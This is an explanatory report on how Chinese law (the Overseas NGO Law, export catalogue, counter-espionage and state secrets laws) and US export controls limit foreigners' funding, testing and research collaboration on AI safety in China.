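# Chinese and US legal limits on foreign participation in AI safety work in China

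## Who takes part in AI safety work in China, and which laws reach them

AI safety work is research, testing, standards work and expert dialogue meant to reduce serious harm from AI systems. In China, universities, state-backed laboratories, companies and a few independent groups do this work, and foreigners join them as co-authors, testers, speakers, funders and investors. Anyone who joins them is subject to both Chinese and US law. Chinese law governs who may operate or fund work in the country and what information, data and technology may leave it. US law governs what knowledge, computing power, model access and money may enter China, and which Chinese organisations may receive them. Parts of US law also bind people who are not American and have never worked in the United States.

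In both China and the US, statutes passed by the legislature rank above regulations, the binding rules that government departments write to fill in the details. China's Overseas NGO Law of 2016 and the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 are both statutes. The most important US regulations for this subject are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them.

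Many of these rules forbid a transaction unless the government grants a licence for it. Many are also list-based controls, which apply only to the technologies or organisations on an official list. China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the export catalogue) covers technologies. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed 40 additions to it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counted 14 outright prohibitions and 26 restrictions that would require a licence. The Entity List, which BIS keeps, covers foreign organisations to which nobody may send items subject to the EAR without a licence.

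### The Chinese organisations

A foreigner looking for a partner will mostly meet the same few names.

- Tsinghua University in Beijing is one of China's foremost universities for science and engineering. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, leads its College of AI. Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, runs an institute there on international AI governance, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, heads a security centre with long-standing ties to US think tanks.
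- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution that exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a government-backed research centre that also evaluates models for safety.
- Zhipu, now Z.ai, is a company that develops the GLM family of models. In May 2024 it became the first Chinese signatory of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge by developers at a summit in Seoul to set risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures.
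- Concordia AI is a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore that calls itself a social enterprise. It evaluates models independently, publishes an annual report on AI safety in China and convenes experts.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, Tsinghua, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory among them, that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes.

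The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tests models and has a leading role in the main industry alliance. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, works at the city level.

CnAISDA's founders meant it to be the main point of contact for foreigners. They launched it in February 2025 beside the AI summit in Paris and described it as China's version of the institutes that Britain and the United States had set up in 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its listed address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support, but it was unclear which department gave that support or on what terms. These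 findings date from June 2025. In July, the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

Because CnAISDA is a network, a foreign partner who wants technical work done will end up dealing with a member institution, and the members differ considerably in how US law treats them or might come to treat them. BAAI is on the Entity List (so is Zhipu, which is not one of the association's core institutions). Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has an arm that serves the military industry, according to Singer and colleagues. Even Tsinghua does military AI research alongside its civilian work, according to *AI entanglements*, a study of European-Chinese collaboration by the German institute MERICS. None of this makes contact with the association unlawful, but a foreign partner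 needs to know which members are involved to determine which rules apply.

Independent groups like Concordia AI are scarce, and this seems to be partly for lack of money. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* says that independent safety work in China has "basically no money". Its author, who lived in Beijing, met many capable people who would have liked to do the work full-time but found hardly any jobs in it. The article argues that China's 2016 Charity Law steers private giving towards state-approved social services under Communist Party leadership, so rich donors have not built a Chinese counterpart to the large Western foundations. This is one observer's explanation, and low interest among donors could produce the same result. If it is right, a modest foreign grant could matter more in Beijing than in London, which would make the rules on foreign funding unusually important.

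### How foreigners take part

Foreign money can enter as a grant, which pays a group or a scholar for a project, or as an investment, where the investor buys a share in a company and expects a return. China and the United States each regulate grants and investments separately. MERICS found that European investors took part in only 3.7 percent of investments in the Chinese AI sector between 2017 and 2022.

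Foreign organizations can also operate inside China. A foundation or other overseas NGO needs a registered representative office to work in the mainland long term. A company would set up a subsidiary or a laboratory, as several European firms have done. An organization could instead lend a researcher to a partner institution for some months, without opening an office or laboratory of its own. US export law can treat the instruction and advice she gives there as a transfer of technology, and regulate it as it would a shipment of equipment.

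Joint research is the most common form of participation and the least formal. MERICS counted nearly 37,000 AI papers with both European and Chinese authors in those six years, and most came from individual scientists working with old contacts rather than from agreements between institutions. So the person who has to notice a legal problem is often a professor working without a lawyer.

China's approach to supervising AI has made model testing more important. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system that relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, without the independent monitors inside companies that the US developer Anthropic has advocated. Foreigners can test models with or without a Chinese partner. Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its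 weaknesses. Testers do not need the developer's help to evaluate a model with open weights, whose parameters are published for anyone to download and run. The US and British governments jointly evaluated one such Chinese model, Kimi K3, and judged it roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier, according to an article in Lawfare.

The same article's writers heard complaints about a lack of compute, the processing power needed for training and testing, from "basically every AI researcher" they met in China. Sharing compute would address that complaint, but US chip controls are meant to limit China's access to it. The writers want those controls reinforced, and they see room for the two countries to cooperate on matters that do not affect which country is ahead.

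People also travel in both directions for conferences and dialogues. The Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the American social scientist Alondra Nelson took part in a safety forum that Concordia AI held in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In October a Concordia AI delegation went to San Francisco to brief staff at OpenAI, Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*. Such exchanges usually face the fewest legal obstacles of any form of participation, but not always. In March 2026, Chinese scientific societies announced a boycott of a leading AI conference after its organisers cited a US sanctions list in barring certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers, according to *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* by Xinhua, China's state news agency.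 Xinhua does not name the conference or the scholars, or establish whether US law required the exclusion or the organisers were being cautious.

### The four questions that decide which law applies

The rules that apply to AI safety work in China depend on who the participant is, where the work happens, what crosses the border and who receives it. Neither China nor the United States has a rule specifically on AI safety collaboration.

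Some rules apply only to certain kinds of people or organisations. Chinese law defines an overseas NGO as a non-profit, non-governmental body founded outside mainland China, so a foundation from Hong Kong or New York qualifies but a commercial company does not. US law uses the category "US person", which broadly covers citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and people inside the country. Some US rules bind US persons wherever they are, so they still apply to an American working in Singapore for a Singaporean institute.

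Which laws apply can depend on where an activity takes place, even when the people and the subject stay the same. The Overseas NGO Law regulates activity in mainland China, so a foreign foundation has to take it into account when holding a workshop in Beijing, but can generally avoid it by holding the workshop in Singapore. Under the EAR, however, an export can occur without anything leaving the United States. If a laboratory in California shows controlled technology or source code to a visiting Chinese researcher, the regulations treat this as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export.

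Beijing mainly regulates data and Chinese technology leaving China, while Washington mainly regulates chips, software, know-how and money entering it. The form of the transfer also matters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that China's proposals of October 2026 would cover the deployment abroad of AI models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), which lets foreign users send questions to a model and get answers over the internet while the model stays on the developer's machines. The US EAR generally does not cover material that its makers have already published, such as a paper or open weights.

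Finally, whether software needs a US export licence can depend on who receives it. The same software may need a licence to go to one Beijing laboratory but not to another, because only the first is on the Entity List.

Suppose a non-profit in California wants to test whether a Beijing laboratory's model would help someone plan a cyberattack. If the weights are open, its staff can download them and run the tests at home, and few of these rules apply. If the non-profit instead sends two testers to work with the laboratory for a month, it is an overseas NGO working in the mainland and may need a Chinese partner to file the project with the police as a temporary activity, unless the separate arrangements for academic exchange cover it. If the laboratory gives the testers an unreleased version of the model to take home, its weights may contain technology in the export catalogue. If their test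 logs record serious weaknesses in a widely used system, the logs could be important data, the Chinese category for data whose leak or misuse may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

The testers have brought unpublished attack software, and they show the laboratory's engineers how to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Both the software and the instruction may be subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). If the laboratory is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), anything subject to the EAR needs a licence, including items that could go to most other Chinese recipients without one. Good intentions do not exempt the project, though they may help with a licence application.

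### Why US law binds people who are not American

All the Chinese rules that would bind an American participant also bind a non-American in the same position. A British institute, for example, would be treated the same way as the Californian one under Chinese law. China defines an overseas NGO by where it was founded, not by its government's relations with Beijing, and Chinese rules on data, secrecy and exported technology make no exception for the British.

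Fewer US limits apply to the institute, but some remain, because US export law covers items as well as people. If the institute buys a server in London containing American-made AI chips, the chips remain subject to the EAR. Sending the server on to Beijing is a re-export, which may need a licence from BIS just as a shipment from Texas would. The regulations also cover some goods made entirely outside the United States, if they contain more than a set share of controlled American components or were made using certain American technology. Similar rules apply to software and technical knowledge. A controlled design that a German engineer received from a US company remains controlled when he explains it to a Chinese colleague in Munich. A method he worked out himself, without controlled American technology, will normally be outside the EAR, though German and EU export law may still apply.

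Some restrictions depend on the user's nationality. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to RANE's *china beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced ai models* (2026). The controls have since ended. A restriction this broad affects Canadian and Japanese safety researchers as well as Chinese ones, even if their research has no connection with China.

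Other American rules depend mainly on whether the participant is a US person, so they restrict foreigners less. The US limits on investment in Chinese AI companies apply to US persons and, in some respects, to foreign businesses they control. A Paris fund with no American owners, managers or partners would ordinarily be outside them. US sanctions could still apply if the fund paid in dollars through an American bank, and the EAR could apply if it gave the Chinese company American processors.

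## China's Overseas NGO Law: operating and funding work in China

The Overseas NGO Law, which took effect on 1 January 2017, covers foreign foundations and research non-profits that want to work in mainland China or pay someone there to work. They can either register a representative office and work for as long as the registration lasts, or have a Chinese partner file a temporary activity on their behalf, for at most one year. Without one of these, they may not run or fund projects in the mainland.

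The police administer the Overseas NGO Law. The Ministry of Public Security drafted it, and China's legislature adopted it in April 2016 by 147 votes to one with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*, a record of its passage. The legislature has amended it once, in November 2017, as part of a package that changed eleven laws. JETRO's *中華人民共和国海外非政府組織国内活動管理法(仮訳)* (2026), a Japanese translation updated in March 2026, lists no later amendment. Practice has changed much more than the text, especially for universities and in Shanghai.

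### Registering a representative office

Under Article 10 of the law, an organisation can open an office only if it has existed legally abroad for at least two years and done substantive work there. It must also be able to bear civil liability in its own right, and its charter must set out purposes that benefit the public. An AI safety group less than two years old therefore cannot open an office. The online magazine ChinaFile publishes the full law in Chinese and English.

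The applicant then needs a supervisory unit, a Chinese government department or approved body that agrees to sponsor it. The police publish a directory of eligible bodies. The law firm Morgan Lewis' guide, *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), mentions the China Association for Science and Technology, which would be a natural candidate for a technical AI group. No unit is required to agree, however. The law sets no deadline for an answer and defines the unit's duties loosely, and officials worry about being held liable for a foreign non-profit's conduct. Morgan Lewis treats getting a unit's agreement as the main bottleneck in the procedure.

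Once a unit consents, the organisation has 30 days to apply to the provincial police, who have 60 days to decide. In practice, registration generally takes six to twelve months, according to *Hope Is With the People*, a 2024 article by the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank.

An office may work only within the subjects and region on its certificate, and it may not open branches, recruit members or raise donations in the mainland. By 31 December each year it must send its supervisory unit a plan of the next year's projects and spending, and once the unit approves the plan, the office must file it with the police. A Chinese accounting firm must audit the office's accounts. The office must also report its local staff's details to the supervisory unit and the police, and publish its annual report on a police website. Because the office has no legal personality, its parent organisation abroad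 is legally responsible for what it does.

### Filing a temporary activity

A small foreign group will usually find a temporary activity more realistic. It needs no supervisory unit and no premises, but it does need a Chinese partner, and Article 16 allows only four kinds:

- state organs, such as a ministry or a city government department;
- people's organisations, the official mass bodies such as the trade union federation;
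- public institutions, the state-run non-profit bodies that include public universities;
- social organisations, meaning non-profits that have registered as such with the Chinese authorities.

Companies are not on the list. This matters in AI, where companies do much of the safety testing and a small research group may have registered as a company because that was easier.

The partner first obtains any approvals Chinese rules require of it, then files with its local police at least 15 days before the activity begins. The filing includes proof that the foreign organisation exists legally, a written agreement between the two sides, a description of the project, evidence of where the money comes from and the partner's bank details. All the project's money in China must pass through that bank account and be accounted for separately. Within 30 days of the project's end, the two sides report their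 activities and spending to the police. If the project needs more than a year, the partner has to file again.

In practice, filing is little easier than asking for permission. Peking University's *北京大学与境外非政府组织合作活动备案管理办法（试行）*, trial rules adopted in November 2020, shows what a professor has to do. She collects signatures from her department, the office responsible for the subject, the finance office (if money is involved) and the international office, and then from the university's leaders. She uploads the papers to the Ministry of Public Security's website, where the police review them and may send them back. If they pass, she books an appointment and takes the originals to the Beijing police office for foreign NGOs, which issues a receipt. The foreign partner's founding documents must be notarized in its home country and authenticated by a Chinese embassy or consulate. All of this has to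 be finished 15 days before the project starts, so a foreign partner who begins a month ahead will probably be too late.

### The ban on unregistered funding

Article 9 forbids an overseas NGO with neither an office nor a filing to carry out activities in the mainland, openly or covertly, or to commission or fund any organisation or individual there to do so. Article 32 forbids anyone in the mainland to accept a commission or funding from such an NGO or to act as its agent. A foundation therefore cannot avoid the rule by calling its grant a consultancy contract, because paying for a service is a commission.

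Some Chinese non-profits have disputed how broadly the law applies. The China Biodiversity Conservation and Green Development Foundation argued in 2024 that it covers only foreign NGOs that carry out their own activities in China, so a Chinese charity may accept a grant from a foreign body that does nothing there except give money. The German Marshall Fund agrees and says that the police have unlawfully confiscated such grants, though it names no case. ChinaFile, however, interprets the law as requiring an office or a filing for "even simply sending funding".

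The wording favours the stricter reading. Article 9 covers NGOs that have no registered presence, and it mentions funding separately from carrying out activities. The Chinese text does not require the paid party to be acting on the NGO's behalf. The ChinaFile translation adds the words "on its behalf", which would leave some room for a grant with no conditions. The Chinese foundation wanted the legislature to write an express permission into the Charity Law, which also suggests the stricter reading. A foreign funder who relies on the looser reading leaves its grantee to defend that reading to the police.

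The ban applies only to activities in mainland China. As the law is written, a foundation that pays for a Beijing researcher to spend six months in Oxford is not funding activity in China, although her university may have its own approval rules.

Even a properly filed project has to stay within certain subjects. Article 3 lists science and technology among the permitted fields, so technical work on AI clearly fits. Article 5 bans conducting or funding profit-making or political activities, but does not define either term. *The Foreign NGOs Management Law*, a critical commentary in the Made in China Journal, points out that much ordinary charitable work is political at some level and could fall under the ban. Testing whether a model gives dangerous help with biology would be hard to call political, but a campaign for a Chinese law limiting the training of large models could easily be considered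 so. A paper of policy recommendations falls somewhere between the two, and whether it is allowed will probably depend more on the attitude of the Chinese partner and the local police than on the law's wording.

The penalties fall on both sides and increase with the kind of violation.

| Conduct | What the authorities can do | Effect on later work in China |
|---|---|---|
| A registered or filed NGO, or its Chinese partner, breaks the terms, for instance by using the wrong bank account, working outside the stated region or failing to report (Article 45) | Warn it or order it to stop, and confiscate unlawful property and gains; in serious cases cancel the registration or end the activity | Five-year ban for the NGO after a cancellation or closure |
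| An NGO works or funds others without an office or a filing (Article 46) | Stop the work, confiscate property and gains, and warn the people responsible or, in serious cases, detain them for up to 10 days; Chinese partners and grantees who knew face the same | Five-year ban for the NGO |
| An NGO takes part in or funds political activity, illegally obtains state secrets, or otherwise harms national security or interests (Article 47) | Cancel the registration or end the activity, and detain the people responsible for up to 15 days if the conduct is not a crime | Five-year ban, or a place on a list of unwelcome organisations, for which the law sets no time limit |

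Article 50 also allows the authorities to deport foreigners or order them to leave. Crimes such as subversion lead to prosecution, and China's espionage and secrecy laws carry heavier penalties than any of these. During an investigation, the police may enter premises, copy documents and inspect bank accounts.

Chinese grantees face more risk than foreign funders. If a foundation in London sends money without a filing, it loses the right to work in China for five years, but Chinese authorities cannot reach its staff unless they travel there. The recipients in Beijing can lose the money and be detained. Article 46 protects a grantee who did not know the filing was missing, but this helps little in practice because the Chinese partner does the filing.

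### Article 53 and the research exception

Chinese universities objected to an early draft that would have put all their work with foreign non-profits under police supervision. In response, the legislature added Article 53. Under this article, other state regulations govern exchanges and cooperation between Chinese and foreign schools, hospitals, research institutes in natural science and engineering, and academic organisations. These are mainly older rules of the education ministry and the State Council, China's cabinet. The bans in Article 5 still apply.

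The exception applies only if the foreign body and the Chinese body are each of a listed kind and their joint work counts as exchange or cooperation. How useful it is depends heavily on who is trying to use it.

The easiest case is a machine-learning laboratory at a foreign university working with one at Tsinghua. Both laboratories are parts of schools, and joint research clearly counts as cooperation. Hogan Lovells' *China's New Law on Foreign NGOs*, a 2016 law-firm analysis, concluded that institutions in this position could take "some comfort" that they needed neither an office nor a filing.

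The exemption would not cover the same laboratory's work with Zhipu, because companies are not among the listed Chinese bodies. It would then matter whether the foreign university is an overseas NGO. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, thought in *China's new foreign NGO management law*, written before the law took effect, that a state university might fall outside the definition as a governmental body. The firm found no clear answer on commercial research with Chinese companies, and suggested that running such work through a commercial subsidiary might lower the risk without removing it. If the university does count as an overseas NGO, Zhipu could not file a temporary activity for it, because a company is not an eligible partner either, so the university would need to bring in a third institution.

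A non-profit technical group that tests models, like the Californian testers in the earlier example, is harder to classify. Testing a neural network for dangerous abilities is engineering in the ordinary sense, so the group could call itself an engineering research institute. But it may also be legally a charity and publish advice to governments, which makes it resemble a think tank, and Article 2 lists think tanks as overseas NGOs. The law does not say how to classify a body that is both, or whether the overseas and Chinese partners must be the same kind of institution. Hogan Lovells raised the second question, using the example of a foreign research institute and a Chinese hospital, but did not answer it. ChinaFile assumes the partners must match, which would be awkward for an independent group whose Chinese partner is a university. Peking University's rules repeat the words of Article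 53 without explaining them, so in practice the decision will fall to the university's international office and ultimately the Beijing police.

The argument is weaker still for a policy think tank, whose best argument is that it is an "academic organisation". In the Chinese text, the words for natural science and engineering could describe only the research institutes, or the academic organisations as well. If they describe only the research institutes, an institute of political science might qualify. Hogan Lovells worried that they describe both, in which case cooperation outside science and engineering would need an office or a filing even with a Chinese counterpart. Since Article 2 names think tanks, a careful one will assume that the law covers it. It can also meet its Chinese colleagues abroad, where the law does not apply. Lu, Xiao and colleagues report in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026)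 that a security centre at Tsinghua held dialogues on AI and international security in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation.

A grant-making foundation has little basis for claiming the Article 53 exemption for academic exchanges. Article 2 lists foundations first among the overseas NGOs the law covers, and Article 53 does not mention them. A grant to Tsinghua is not an academic exchange merely because the recipient is a university. Peking University's rules require foreign donations to go through the same chain of approvals.

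### How the police drew the universities in

Even where Article 53 clearly applies, it protects less than its wording suggests. *Securitizing Overseas Nonprofit Work in China*, a November 2021 paper by the American law professor Mark Sidel, describes how the Ministry of Public Security worked around it. In 2018 and 2019 the ministry held many meetings and training sessions to bring universities and research institutes into the NGO system. Universities across the country then wrote their own restrictive rules, which required approval from party committees, academic leaders and internal security offices even for small projects. Sidel concluded that the separate channel under Article 53 had shrunk to almost nothing, and that academics now had to satisfy both the police and the education authorities.

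Peking University's rules exempt exchanges that fall under Article 53, but they also require police notice for contacts that the law barely mentions, such as inviting someone from a foreign NGO to speak at a conference. The university need not file a temporary activity for such a visit if four conditions hold: Chinese universities organise the event and the NGO's people attend only as guests; the Chinese side pays; the two sides have signed no contract or cooperation agreement for it; and nobody publishes the results in the NGO's name. Even then, the university must notify the Beijing police at least ten days ahead.

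Under these conditions, an AI safety researcher from a foreign think tank can give a talk at a Beijing university at the university's expense with ten days' notice. If her think tank pays for refreshments or puts its logo on the event summary, the event no longer meets the conditions.

Sidel's conclusion probably goes too far for ordinary co-authorship. He wrote during the pandemic, when travel had stopped anyway, and MERICS found that most European-Chinese AI papers come from individual scientists who already know each other. They can write a paper by email without the contract, budget or event that would trigger the approvals. His account fits institutional projects much better, and a foreign safety organisation would usually propose that kind of project.

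### A one-year grant to a group in Beijing

Suppose a London foundation with no office in China wants to give a small group in Beijing a grant to test Chinese models for a year. The foundation is an overseas NGO and Article 53 does not exempt it, so someone has to file the work as a temporary activity.

Who can file and receive the money then depends on how the recipient group is registered. If it is a registered social organisation, it is an eligible partner and can sign the agreement, file with the Beijing police, receive the money in its own account and report at the end. If it belongs to a public university, the university files and receives the money in its account.

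If the group is a company, it cannot be the partner. Calling itself a social enterprise, as Concordia AI does, does not change this, because social enterprises are not one of the four eligible kinds of partner and may well be registered as companies. The foundation would have to find a university or a registered non-profit to act as partner and hold the money. The law does not address whether that partner could then pay the company to do some of the testing. Naming the company and describing its work in an agreement submitted to the police with the other papers would at least disclose the arrangement. If the partner only passes the money along, the arrangement looks like the covert funding that Article 9 forbids, and the police could also object that the grant finances a profit-making business.

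The group could try to register as a social organisation, but this is often difficult. According to *The Foreign NGOs Management Law*, most Chinese NGOs in politically sensitive fields could not do so, which left them almost no lawful way to receive foreign money. AI safety is not sensitive in the way labour rights are, so a technical group may have a better chance of registering. Still, the rule on legal form blocks some foreign funding for groups that, according to ChinaTalk, have almost no domestic funding.

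The foundation might instead open its own office. The list of four kinds of partner applies only to temporary activities, so on the text a registered office could fund a company's non-profit work, provided that its supervisory unit had approved the project in the annual plan. That is a lot of trouble for one grant, and it is not quick afterwards either. Give2Asia, an American organisation that passes donations to charities in Asia and has a registered office in China, needs three to four months to get each grant approved, according to the German Marshall Fund. (An American foundation would have to check US sanctions rules on the same payment.)

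If the foundation works through a partner, it should therefore determine the recipient's legal form before discussing the research, and allow some months for the paperwork. A second year of testing would need a new filing, which the police would not have to treat as a formality.

### The government's reasons and the effects

The Chinese government presented the law as a way to bring order to foreign NGOs' work. A vice minister of public security introduced the draft in December 2014 with a statement, *关于《中华人民共和国境外非政府组织管理法（草案）》的说明* (Yang, 2016). He said that foreign NGOs had played a positive part in the growth of Chinese charity, but that their number had risen and the Communist Party's leadership had called for closer management of them. A law would regulate their work, protect their lawful rights and promote exchange, he said. These claims had some basis, since many foreign NGOs had until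 then worked in China with no clear legal status, and a group that registers can now open a bank account, employ staff and obtain work permits.

Officials openly gave security as the other reason. When the law took effect, Hao Yunhong, the police official in charge of foreign NGOs, said his ministry's role would keep them from harming national security, according to The China Project's *How China regulates foreign non-governmental organizations*. In the same article, Jessica Batke, an editor at ChinaFile, recalled that observers had expected more paperwork but no great change, until they saw that the police would be in charge.

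Official figures show that the system is growing. By the end of May 2017, five months after the law took effect, foreign NGOs had registered 99 offices and partners had filed 76 temporary activities, according to the China Philanthropy Research Institute's *《境外非政府组织境内活动管理法》实施情况分析报告* (2017). In late 2021, Sidel gave totals of 591 offices and 3,755 filings. As of 2024, foreign NGOs had registered 758 offices, 86 of which had closed, and partners had filed 6,265 temporary activities. Morgan Lewis counted 728 open offices in March 2026, with 62 new ones in 2025, the most in five years.

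Critics compare these numbers with earlier estimates, which the German Marshall Fund puts at 1,000 to 6,000 foreign NGOs active in China in the mid-2010s. That range is too wide, and includes too many unregistered groups, to show how many left. The change in what the groups do is better evidence. In 2012 the largest fields were the environment, health and education. By 2022 trade and international relations were the two largest, the environment had fallen to seventh, and human rights groups had no registered presence. Sidel also found that about half of the offices belonged to business and trade associations. The police seem to have let in the kinds of organisation the government finds useful and kept out most others.

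None of these counts has a category for AI, so they do not show whether any foreign body has ever registered an office or filed an activity for AI safety work. ChinaFile used to turn the police data into searchable tables, but it has closed that project, so a foundation looking for a precedent would have to go through the ministry's website in Chinese. The pattern in other fields suggests that an association writing technical standards would find a sponsor more easily than a group that advises on policy.

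### Shanghai's schemes for technology bodies

Shanghai has tried to remove the bottleneck for this sort of organisation. Pudong, the district that contains the city's financial centre, adopted rules for "international economic organisations" that run from January 2025 to the end of 2029. The rules cover scientific as well as economic non-profits from abroad, according to the Shanghai government's *Pudong issues regulation to attract intl economic organizations* (2024). An organisation that opens its office inside the free trade zone may ask the zone's administrative committee to be its supervisory unit, so it no longer has to persuade a ministry or a city department. It may also charge reasonable fees for its registered non-profit activities. In Pudong, at least, this settles a worry that Article 5 had raised for organisations that depend on income from training courses or conference tickets.

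Lin-gang, a newer development area within the free trade zone, went further in January 2026. Its administration acts as supervisory unit for technology bodies and most economic ones, according to the Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Lin-gang issues new policies for international organizations* (2026). It also offers up to 1 million yuan (about $143,000) for settling there, up to the same amount for each project that involves local firms in writing international industry standards, and half the cost of a global event, up to 2 million yuan. Resident organisations get easier access to the global internet for academic research, which helps people who use foreign papers and code every day. The administration also helps bodies not registered in China to file temporary activities, though they still need an eligible partner. The policy runs to the end of 2028.

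The national law still applies under both schemes. The police still decide on registration, the two-year rule and Article 5 still apply, and annual plans and audits are still required. Morgan Lewis, which is enthusiastic about both schemes, notes that the Pudong incentives have so far been set out only in general terms.

The schemes are also meant to serve industry, and Pudong wants organisations that fit its industrial and value chains. The Pudong New Area Commerce Commission's *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第030号提案的答复* (2025) counted 46 international economic organisations in the district, including the Shanghai offices of the World Association of Nuclear Operators and of the TIC Council, a trade body for companies that test, inspect and certify products. Both are encouraging models for AI safety, since one exists to prevent accidents in a dangerous technology and the other represents professional testers.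 An association for AI evaluators would look familiar to officials who have already approved those two, but a think tank that studies catastrophic risk and sells no products or services would find it harder to show how it fits a value chain.

The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality's *Shanghai Global Science and Technology Partnership Plan* (2026), issued in April, encourages foreign science and technology NGOs to open offices in Shanghai. It also encourages local institutions to found new international organisations with foreign partners in fields including AI. A foreign group that co-founded such an organisation might not need its own office, but the plan does not specify which law the organisation would register under, or whether its foreign members could fund it without a filing.

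## China's counter-espionage and secrecy laws, and limits on researchers' travel

A foreign organisation that complies fully with the Overseas NGO Law can still break China's laws on espionage and state secrets. These laws apply to everyone, including the visiting professors and company staff whom the NGO rules do not cover, and penalties can include years in prison. They matter to AI safety researchers because much of the work involves asking how a powerful technology fails and who guards it, and recording the answers.

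### What counts as espionage

China's legislature revised the Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, and the revision took effect on 1 July. In the National People's Congress' English text, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), Article 4 lists five kinds of espionage and then a catch-all for "other espionage activities".

Four of the five specific acts that Article 4 of the Counter-Espionage Law defines as espionage involve an "espionage organization" or an enemy: harming national security with or for such an organization, joining one or accepting a task from it, attacking the networks of state bodies or critical infrastructure for it, and pointing out targets to an enemy. The article does not specify which foreign bodies count as espionage organizations.

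The fifth kind of espionage doesn't require a spy agency's involvement, so it is the one that foreign universities and foundations have to worry about. It covers any overseas institution, organisation or individual that steals, spies out, illegally buys or illegally provides certain information. It also covers anyone they instigate or fund to do so, and any Chinese person or body that colludes in it. A Beijing researcher on a foreign grant therefore faces the same legal risk as the funder and is much easier to arrest.

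Until 2023, China's Counter-Espionage Law protected only state secrets and intelligence. The 2023 revision added "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". Article 4 of the revised law does not define national security or interests, and it does not specify how closely a document must relate to them or when asking questions becomes "spying out".

Under the wording of the Counter-Espionage Law, a person has to steal, spy out, or illegally buy or provide something, so reading a published paper or downloading open weights is not espionage under any ordinary interpretation. In a criminal case, the national or provincial secrecy department decides under Article 38 whether material is a state secret or intelligence. But it decides only after the researcher has obtained the material, and Article 38 does not mention the category added in 2023.

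The added words may also make less difference in criminal trials than they seem to. When the revision took effect, the Criminal Law's offence of passing information abroad still covered only state secrets and intelligence. But the Supreme People's Court had already defined intelligence broadly in 2001, as undisclosed matters that bear on national security and interests. Under the same interpretation, a court can convict someone for passing on an unmarked document if they should have known that it bore on national security.

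### What investigators can do, and the penalties

The Ministry of State Security and its local bureaus enforce the law. Articles 24 to 33 allow their officers to:

- question people, who must answer truthfully and hand over evidence;
- examine the phones, computers and software of "relevant" people and organisations, a wider group than suspects;
- read and take documents and data;
- search people and premises and freeze property when investigating espionage;
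- summon someone for up to eight hours, or 24 in complex cases;
- have border officers stop anyone they suspect of espionage from leaving China, whatever that person's nationality.

A senior official in the state security system approves searches and device checks, and the law does not require a judge's warrant. At least two officers must carry them out, and they must film important searches.

Safety researchers often promise interviewees anonymity, but they cannot guarantee it in China, because officers may read their notes and the law requires them to answer officers' questions. If a researcher records a laboratory engineer's complaint about weak safeguards, the engineer bears most of the risk.

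For espionage that falls short of a crime, the law provides for a warning, up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), or more if the illegal gains were larger. Organisations can be fined up to 500,000 yuan on the same basis. Anyone who knowingly supplies a spy with money, premises or technical help faces the same penalties. The ministry can also order a foreigner to leave, and anyone it deports may not return for ten years.

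Criminal penalties are far heavier. Under the Criminal Law, espionage carries ten years to life in prison, or three to ten years in less serious cases. Passing state secrets or intelligence abroad normally carries five to ten years. Both crimes can carry a death sentence in the most serious cases.

### State secrets and work secrets

The State Secrets Law (National People's Congress, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024), which the legislature revised in February 2024, determines much of what counts as protected information. Article 2 defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that officials have classified by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a set time. The categories in Article 13 include not only defence and diplomacy but also science and technology and economic and social development,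 so they easily cover AI.

Something in one of those categories becomes secret only when officials classify it, using official lists. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *国家秘密定密管理规定*, rules in force since May 2025, require them to classify as little and as precisely as possible. Officials must also mark secret documents. A foreigner cannot simply check the lists, because the law requires officials to publish them only "within the relevant scope", meaning to the people who need them. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a side-by-side comparison in Chinese of the old law, the draft and the final text, shows this wording in Article 15.

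Article 36 of the revision also requires secrecy departments to guard against leaks that arise when someone gathers and links data, and it requires extra protection where the combined result is a state secret. A researcher could therefore collect records that are each harmless and end up with a file that officials regard as secret.

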